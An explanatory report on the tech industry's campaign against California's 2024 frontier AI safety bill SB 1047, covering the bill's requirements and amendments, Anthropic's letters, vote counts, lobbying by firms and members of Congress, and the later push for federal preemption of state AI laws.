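# Industry opposition to California's SB 1047 and the push for federal preemption of state AI laws

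## How states and Washington share the power to regulate AI

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. AI developers, investors and allied politicians campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Since 2025, parts of the same industry, joined by the Trump administration, have pursued the broader aim of federal preemption, which means using federal law to displace state law, in this case every state's AI laws at once. They have not achieved it. The main attempts of the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

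Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, the most capable and most expensive models to train at a given time. Older federal statutes on fraud or discrimination still apply to companies that use AI, but none requires a developer to publish a safety plan for a frontier model or report a serious accident with one. States can legislate where Congress has not because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. Schmidt, in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, notes that several major state laws began to impose safety and accountability duties on AI developers on 1 January 2026.

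California has more influence over AI regulation than other states, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. Its rules can also affect users elsewhere, because a developer trains a frontier model once and then offers it everywhere. If California requires a safety test before release, users in Ohio get a tested model too, and anyone can read a safety plan that a company publishes for Californians. A company could avoid the rules by keeping its model out of the state, but few would give up a market of nearly 40 million people. Rules about a finished product, such as labels on a chatbot, have less effect outside California because a company can apply them in that state alone.

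Opponents object that this lets California govern people who cannot vote there. Their constitutional argument rests on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. In *AI Executive Order Presentation*, Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators that the doctrine probably does not bar state AI laws, since they do not seem to target those businesses intentionally.

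### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly and works in two-year sessions, according to the California Energy Commission. A bill starts in the house of the member who writes it. One or more policy committees examine its content, the appropriations committee examines its cost, and then the whole house votes. Most bills need a simple majority, which is 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California Globe. The second house then repeats the process. The California Budget & Policy Center says the second house usually amends the bill, and if it does, the first house must vote again to accept the changes.

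Each of these stages gives organised opponents a chance to defeat a bill or bargain for a weaker text. Their last chance is with the governor, who can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The governor normally has 12 days to decide, but has 30 for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session, as SB 1047 did.

The California legislature has 60 days to override a veto by a two-thirds vote of each house, which means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Legislators last overrode a vetoed bill in July 1979, when they defeated Governor Jerry Brown twice in 11 days, though Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024) also records an override of a single budget item in February 1980. CalMatters (2024) found that nearly all of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with more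 than two-thirds support, so the same votes would have been enough to override him. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, attributed legislators' reluctance to party loyalty and self-protection, since a governor who has lost an override tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted for it. Opponents who fail to stop a bill in either house can therefore still defeat it by persuading the governor to veto it.

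### Preemption and its kinds

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when a state's law conflicts with it. Courts base the doctrine of preemption on this clause. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes the different types of preemption.

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. In 1978 the Airline Deregulation Act removed most federal control over domestic air travel. To keep states from imposing their own controls, Congress also barred them from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. When states later tried to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertise fares, the Supreme Court held that the Act preempted them. Congress blocked state rules without putting comparable federal rules in their place, and the 2025 proposal for a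 moratorium on state AI laws would have done much the same. Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to states, so the Court reads the airline clause as giving airlines a right under federal law.

How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. The phrase "related to" is very broad. The Federal Railroad Safety Act displaces state rules only where a federal regulation is "covering" the same subject. The Court has read that word more narrowly, requiring the federal rule to substantially subsume the subject of the state rule. Congress can also add a savings clause, which lists kinds of state law that survive.

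Preemption can also be implied. The simplest case is a conflict between federal and state law. In the Court's own example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. No avocado can satisfy both, so the state law gives way. A court may also find a conflict where a state law obstructs the purposes of Congress, although some justices distrust that reasoning because it lets judges strike down state laws over aims that Congress never enacted. In a few fields, such as nuclear safety, federal law leaves states no room to regulate. Implied preemption in any form requires relevant federal law, and there is very little on frontier AI.

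The terms "floor" and "ceiling" describe how much freedom a federal rule leaves to the states. Under a floor, states may be stricter than the federal rule but not laxer. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which preempts weaker state pollution standards but allows stronger ones. Duke University (2022) says a floor is usually written as an express preemption clause plus a savings clause that preserves stricter state laws.

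A federal ceiling bars states from going further than the federal rule. Federal car-safety regulations once let manufacturers choose among several devices for protecting occupants, because the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of them on the road while airbags were still new. A plaintiff sued Honda under state law for designing a car without a driver's airbag. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked the claim, since a state duty to install airbags would have removed the choice regulators meant to give manufacturers. Eleven years later it allowed a similar claim against Mazda over rear seatbelts, because preserving the manufacturer's choice had not been an important federal aim in that case. A ceiling can therefore exist even if no statute expressly creates one, and companies and states may learn only in court whether one applies.

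The president cannot take any of these routes alone. The Supremacy Clause gives supremacy to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and a president cannot make a statute. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It cannot directly preempt a state law, as Sehgal told the Vermont legislators, though a federal regulation can if Congress has given the agency power to issue it. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 to push back state AI laws, "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law", according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. It directs agencies to look for lawsuits, regulations and grant conditions that might do so. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) rated success "far from certain".

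### Regulatory capture

Each side of this dispute accuses the other of serving "regulatory capture", but they often mean different things by it. The older meaning comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry tends to acquire its own regulation and run it for its own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the idea to technology and expects AI rules to entrench the biggest firms against newcomers, so capture in this sense means too much regulation.

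*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition of capture. Capture occurs when industry influence causes a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, including weak regulation or none at all. Lobbying that fails or leads to a good law is not capture. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires deciding what the public interest is, and the experts in the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

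The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, just before the SB 1047 fight began. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them European. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of channels through which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Five channels each came up in three to six interviews, and the table gives exact counts for the rest.

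| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, testify and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies share favourable facts and withhold others | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
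| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
| Revolving door | People move between government and industry jobs | 3 to 6 |
| Group identity | Officials side with people they see as their own kind | 3 to 6 |
| Relationship networks | Officials adopt the views of people they know | 3 to 6 |
| Private regulator capture | Companies influence auditors and standards bodies | 3 to 6 |
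| Public relations | Companies appeal to the public directly | 3 to 6 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give to campaigns or to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall a process from within | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies flood officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Most interviewees worried about rules that were too weak, and only three mentioned the use of regulation against competitors. Most also did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. These counts show what a small, non-random group of outsiders noticed at the start of 2024, but they do not measure how much any channel changes a law. Wei and colleagues warn that the pattern may shift once there are real rules to fight over. Experts rated donations important in only four interviews, for example, but one more expected them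 to become important.

Later research is mixed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications for them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments to federal agencies and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments, but the finding does not cover private meetings.

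### The main actors

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build the models at issue and have often disagreed about which rules they could accept. Venture capital firms, most visibly Andreessen Horowitz, finance AI start-ups and had promised by 2023 to fund candidates who shared their view of regulation. Trade associations such as TechNet lobby for many companies. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such groups generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI.

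AI safety organisations press for binding rules because they fear catastrophic accidents and misuse. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), defend state laws mainly to protect privacy and consumers. State legislators and governors of both parties write and sign those laws. The Trump administration wants far fewer of them, and MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes it directly pressuring Republican allies in Florida and Utah. Only Congress can enact a preemption statute, and its members have split over whether to do so and on what terms.

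### Timeline, February 2024 to December 2026

- **February 2024:** State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **August 2024:** The California legislature passes the bill.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes it.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier AI.
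- **November 2025:** House Republican leaders consider putting preemption into the annual defence bill, as Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, recounts.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act on frontier developers.
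- **January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect, and Attorney General Pam Bondi sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **14 May 2026:** Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law before any court has ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose a three-year preemption of state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
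- **July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law can override state AI laws like Colorado's. Obernolte and Trahan put forward a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win the House. On 19 November Trahan calls for "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws standing.
- **Early December 2026:** Congress has still passed no preemption statute, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

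## What SB 1047 would have required and how it was amended

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve versions of the text over seven months. Newsom vetoed the last, the enrolled bill.

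### Which models the enrolled bill covered

The enrolled text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. No model met this definition when the Assembly took up the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the threshold.

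A company could also have created a covered model by fine-tuning someone else's, or training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated both computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation, so a start-up that spent $50 million on training would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency decided.

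The bill's duties all concerned "critical harm", which it defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. A final clause added "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Biased hiring software or a defamatory chatbot would have fallen well outside the definition.

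### What a developer had to do

A developer would have had to do most of the compliance work before training began. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated state-level hackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its safeguards, how it would test for critical harm, and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and send it to the state Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

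The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers, who release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download. The enrolled bill limited the duty to training runs, models and modified copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had released its weights would not have needed a way to shut down copies on other people's computers.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. It could have used the model internally only for training, evaluation or legal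 compliance, so using it to do the company's own research would have broken the law.

Other duties continued for as long as the model stayed in use:

- **Statement of compliance:** The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign one within 30 days of first use or release, and again every year.
- **Audit:** From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report.
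- **Review:** The developer had to re-examine its protocol and safeguards every year.
- **Incident reports:** The developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request. An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner. They would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even to models below the thresholds and to companies that had broken no law. The bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers would have had to run an anonymous internal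 reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

The bill also set rules for operators of large computing clusters, defined as those able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to collect identity and payment details, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep the records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's training run.

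The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance. It also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. A 14-member consortium would have designed the cluster, but only if a later state budget funded the work.

### Penalties, with a worked example

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the largest fines applied only to violations in 2026 or later that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for each later violation. Cluster operators and auditors faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for a set of related violations.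 The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing power and used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The model would have been covered by the bill, and the company would have owed every duty of a developer. Its maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for each later one. If the company only failed to publish its protocol, and nobody was harmed or put in imminent danger, these fines would not have applied, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order publication.

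Company B then fine-tunes A's model for $5 million. B has not spent enough to become a developer, so it has no duties under the developer rules. A's position is less clear because of what seems to be a drafting mistake. The bill made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but the enrolled text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. The June version did not have this condition. If the enrolled text is read literally, B's model is neither a covered model nor a derivative. A would still have had obligations, because its protocol had to address the risk that others would modify the model, and its own model might have "materially enabled" any harm that B's version caused.

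If B spends $12 million, it passes the cost test, and whether it counts as a developer depends on how much computing power the money buys. If A's $150 million paid for 1.5 × 10^26 operations, B's $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25 at the same price, less than half of the 3 × 10^25 it would need. B's model is then a derivative, so A must take reasonable care over it and B again has no duties. B becomes a developer only if computing power costs $400,000 or less per 10^24 operations. At that price, A's budget would have bought 3.75 × 10^26 operations.

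| Case | Who has a developer's duties | Maximum first penalty | Maximum for each later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the model for $150 million | A | $15 million | $45 million |
| B fine-tunes it for $5 million | A, for its original model | A: $15 million | A: $45 million |
| B fine-tunes it for $12 million, under 3 × 10^25 operations | A, for its model and the derivative | A: $15 million | A: $45 million |
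| B fine-tunes it for $12 million, at least 3 × 10^25 operations | A for its model, B for the new one | B: $1.2 million | B: $3.6 million |

B's figures in the last row assume that a court would count only the fine-tuning, though the bill did not settle this. If the court also counted the original training, the base would be $162 million and B's maximum penalties would rise to $16.2 million and $48.6 million.

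These fines are small compared with the $500 million in damage that could make an event a critical harm. A company able to spend $150 million on one training run would have had more to fear from a suit for damages after a disaster. The central question in that suit would have been whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

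### How the text changed between March and August

Wiener rewrote the February text on 20 March, and the first committee to hear the bill considered that version. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the March version's main provisions. The June column in the table shows the bill as the Assembly privacy committee amended it on 18 June, and the August column shows the enrolled text.

| Provision | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 | Who had asked for the change |
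|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models the developer judges safe | "Positive safety determination", made before training | Abolished, after a spell as the "limited duty exemption" | None | The California Chamber of Commerce attacked it, and the privacy committee abolished it |
| Standard for developers | Must "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability to earn the exemption | Protocol must give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Must take "reasonable care" | Anthropic |
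| Perjury | Applies to false certifications | Still applies | No perjury penalty | Anthropic; the Chamber's coalition had objected to criminal liability |
| Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Part of the Department of Technology | Part of the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No division; the agency and a nine-member board keep some of its powers | Anthropic |
| Fines before any harm | Available, up to 10% then 30% of development cost excluding labour | Same | Only after harm or an imminent threat, and on computing cost alone | Anthropic |
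| Outside audits | At the developer's discretion | Compulsory from 2028, with a certificate needed before release | Compulsory every year from 2026, with no certificate needed | The privacy committee made them compulsory |

Business objections did not always weaken the bill, as the history of the positive safety determination shows. The March version required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Those that could were exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce, a statewide business lobby, opposed the requirement from the start. It also argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government (CalChamber, 2024). By June the provision had become an optional "limited duty exemption", but the Chamber still saw a catch-22. It said developers had to train a model to test it but could not begin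 training until they had decided whether the exemption applied.

The privacy committee agreed with the Chamber that the timing was confusing. It removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model would owe the full set of duties. Its analysts added that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models of that size as risky. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

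The committee also closed a loophole that would have let a developer escape its duties by copying a model onto different hardware and calling the copy a derivative. An earlier draft required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably meant only that they had to try not to, and the committee replaced this with a prohibition. It relaxed the shutdown duty for open-source developers by limiting it to copies under the developer's control.

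Industry made larger gains in August. On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) describes these amendments as a response to industry advice. Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

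The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard from the model's risk to the developer's conduct. To provide reasonable assurance, a protocol would have had to support the conclusion that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk. A developer that took reasonable care could meet the new standard even if it turned out to be wrong about its model. California courts already apply a test similar to reasonable care, because the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care.

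### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated, wrote on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all of the company's proposed changes. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It objected mainly that the state would set safety standards, and fine companies for missing them, in a field where nobody yet knew what worked. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product.

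Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would step in before a catastrophe only if a company had no protocol, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack, where courts would not blame the laptop's maker because it could not prevent the attack. It argued that AI developers do have a duty because they can train their models to refuse.

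Anthropic's letter listed six main changes and nine smaller ones. Four of the fifteen appear in the enrolled bill more or less as Anthropic wanted, six appear in part, and five do not appear.

| Anthropic's request | In the enrolled bill? |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly: fines need harm or an imminent threat, but court orders do not |
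| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Partly: the agency can also lower computing thresholds, issue guidance and regulate audits |
| Drop uniform pricing for models and computing power | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | No |
| Narrow whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | No |
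| Ask for less exact and reproducible descriptions of tests | Partly: developers record reproducible details before release instead of in the protocol |
| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before release | Yes: the release rules exempt "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Yes |
| Exclude military and intelligence uses from critical harm, and drop the clause on "other grave harms" | No |
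| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with a regulator | Partly: they publish it and also send it to the Attorney General |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No |
| Count a fine-tune as a new model above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, plus a computing threshold |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights, as a legal remedy, with secure storage | Partly: the bill names neither, but a court can order any relief it finds appropriate |
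| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No |

The count understates what Anthropic obtained, because abolishing the new regulator and restricting fines mattered far more than the deadline for incident reports. It also doesn't show that Anthropic alone caused the changes, since other opponents had made some of the same complaints. Still, the amendments removed the uniform pricing rule, the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division within a month of the letter, and Wiener named Anthropic when he explained the changes.

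Anthropic had warned that it might not support the bill if lawmakers adopted only some of its proposed changes. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

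In its August letter, Anthropic most valued the bill's link between protocols and liability, and its requirement that every large developer adopt a protocol and be honest about it, since nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. Anthropic still worried about enforcement before any harm occurred. Auditors would have to judge compliance with the whole bill, including its broad language on reasonable care, and the Attorney General could still seek a court order over any provision. Anthropic thought these burdens manageable if officials used their powers with restraint. It also doubted that Congress would act in time, although it accepted that national security risks might in theory be a federal matter.

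### How far the pressure had changed the bill

"Halfway" fairly describes the changes to enforcement. By August the bill had lost the specialised regulator to oversee developers, the threat of perjury charges against executives, and the power to fine a company whose violation had put nobody in danger. These had been its main tools for making companies behave well before an accident, and their replacement was mostly the threat of liability afterwards.

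However, the amendments may have expanded the Attorney General's power to obtain court orders. As the Senate and Assembly committees described the March and June versions, the Attorney General could obtain them only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The enrolled bill did not include that condition. An Attorney General who learned that a company had trained a covered model without a protocol could not have fined it but could have sought a court order immediately.

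The duties changed much less. Under the August version, a developer still had to write a protocol, test its model, build in a way to shut it down, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also had to undergo an annual audit, which the March version had made optional. Anthropic noted that a developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but the audits would have started two years earlier than under the June text.

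Companies willing to accept some state regulation therefore gained a good deal from the negotiations, but opponents who wanted no state law gained little, because only abandoning the bill would have satisfied them. Under the enrolled text, the act would not apply where federal law preempted it, which would have been true without that provision. Democrats in Congress who had criticised the bill acknowledged the August improvements, but the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct".

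### The votes

Published accounts of the final votes differ. Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, while Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave 49 to 15. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favour and 16 against. Early counts can become outdated because members may change their votes afterwards, as one did on another bill that day. For the final Senate vote, Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave 29 to 9, while the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records 30 to 9.

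| Date in 2024 | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
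| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Opposition grew even as Wiener made concessions. One senator voted against the stricter bill in May, and nine voted against the milder one in August. In the Assembly, 15 members did not vote. The amendments may still have kept some members from defecting.

The Assembly's 48 votes for the bill were six short of the number needed to override a veto, though the Senate's 30 would have been enough. Most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with enough votes for an override.

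## The campaign against SB 1047 and the arguments it made

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis. The opponents included most of the large AI developers, venture capital firms, state and national business lobbies, Democratic members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Mozilla, the open-source organisation behind the Firefox browser, also criticised the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

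### Investors and founders

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most public campaign. In June 2024, a16z partner Midha (2024) told founders in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that the bill would crush open-source research and drive start-ups out of the state. He asked Californians to phone their Assembly members before the August vote and to complain on Twitter, where he said many legislators pay attention. The firm also launched a website with a form letter for voters to send and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

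Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter that more than 130 founders signed. They wrote that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to a CalMatters article that Local News Matters republished.

Senator Wiener answered both firms on 1 July. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) said that he had asked Y Combinator for advice in 2023, before he wrote the bill, and that neither firm had yet sent him a detailed proposal for improving it. He also debated critics in person, at a town hall at the code-hosting company GitHub and at Y Combinator's headquarters in late July. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said afterwards that he had not changed his mind, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

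### Developers, trade associations and lobbying money

The large developers mostly worked through letters and lobbyists. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta wrote in June that the bill would discourage the release of free models such as its own Llama. An Assembly analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and Meta as having "concerns". OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, KQED reported.

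Trade associations sent letters at each stage of the bill. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto on 22 August, before the Assembly had voted, and the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association asked for one on 30 August. Eight business and policy groups signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), including the Bay Area Council, the Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute. A company can oppose a bill through such groups without signing anything itself. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to an association that did, though members do not always share an association's position.

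Public filings don't show how much the industry spent on SB 1047. California requires organisations to report their total lobbying costs each quarter, but not the cost per bill or which officials their lobbyists met. The most cited figure is the more than $10.7 million that Google reported for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade, according to CalMatters. LAist found that Google had averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year and had never before spent more than $1.3 million in a quarter.

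Most of that money had little to do with AI safety. Google gave $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, and the two groups spent nearly all of it on a media campaign against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for Google's other lobbying that quarter, including on SB 1047. Total lobbying spending in California reached a record of about $540 million in 2024, but CalMatters warns that its data count some payments twice, once when a company pays an association and again when the association spends the money.

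### Academics

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, was the bill's best-known academic opponent. In an op-ed in *Fortune*, she called its limits on open-source development a "death knell" for academic AI, because students and researchers who cannot afford to train large models study the ones that companies release. CalChamber (2024), the state business lobby, circulated her argument to its members. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as Lovely (2024) reported in *The Nation*.

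### Members of Congress

On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill rested on immature science and would drive companies away (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She praised its public computing cluster and whistleblower protections but asked the legislature to set the rest aside for further study. Wiener replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that he had not known of her concerns until his staff received her letter. She had also complained that the bill was moving quickly, and he pointed out that he had published an outline in September 2023.

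On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Scott Peters, asked Governor Newsom in a letter to veto the bill if it reached him. They said it would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", and conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill. The Appropriations Committee weakened the bill the same day, which made part of the letter out of date. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August to say that their main objections remained. They added that they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, but thought the state should defer to Congress in this case.

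Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, represents San Francisco, as Wiener did in the state Senate. In a statement that week, she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful". Politico reported speculation that she wanted to weaken Wiener as a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi denied it and told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

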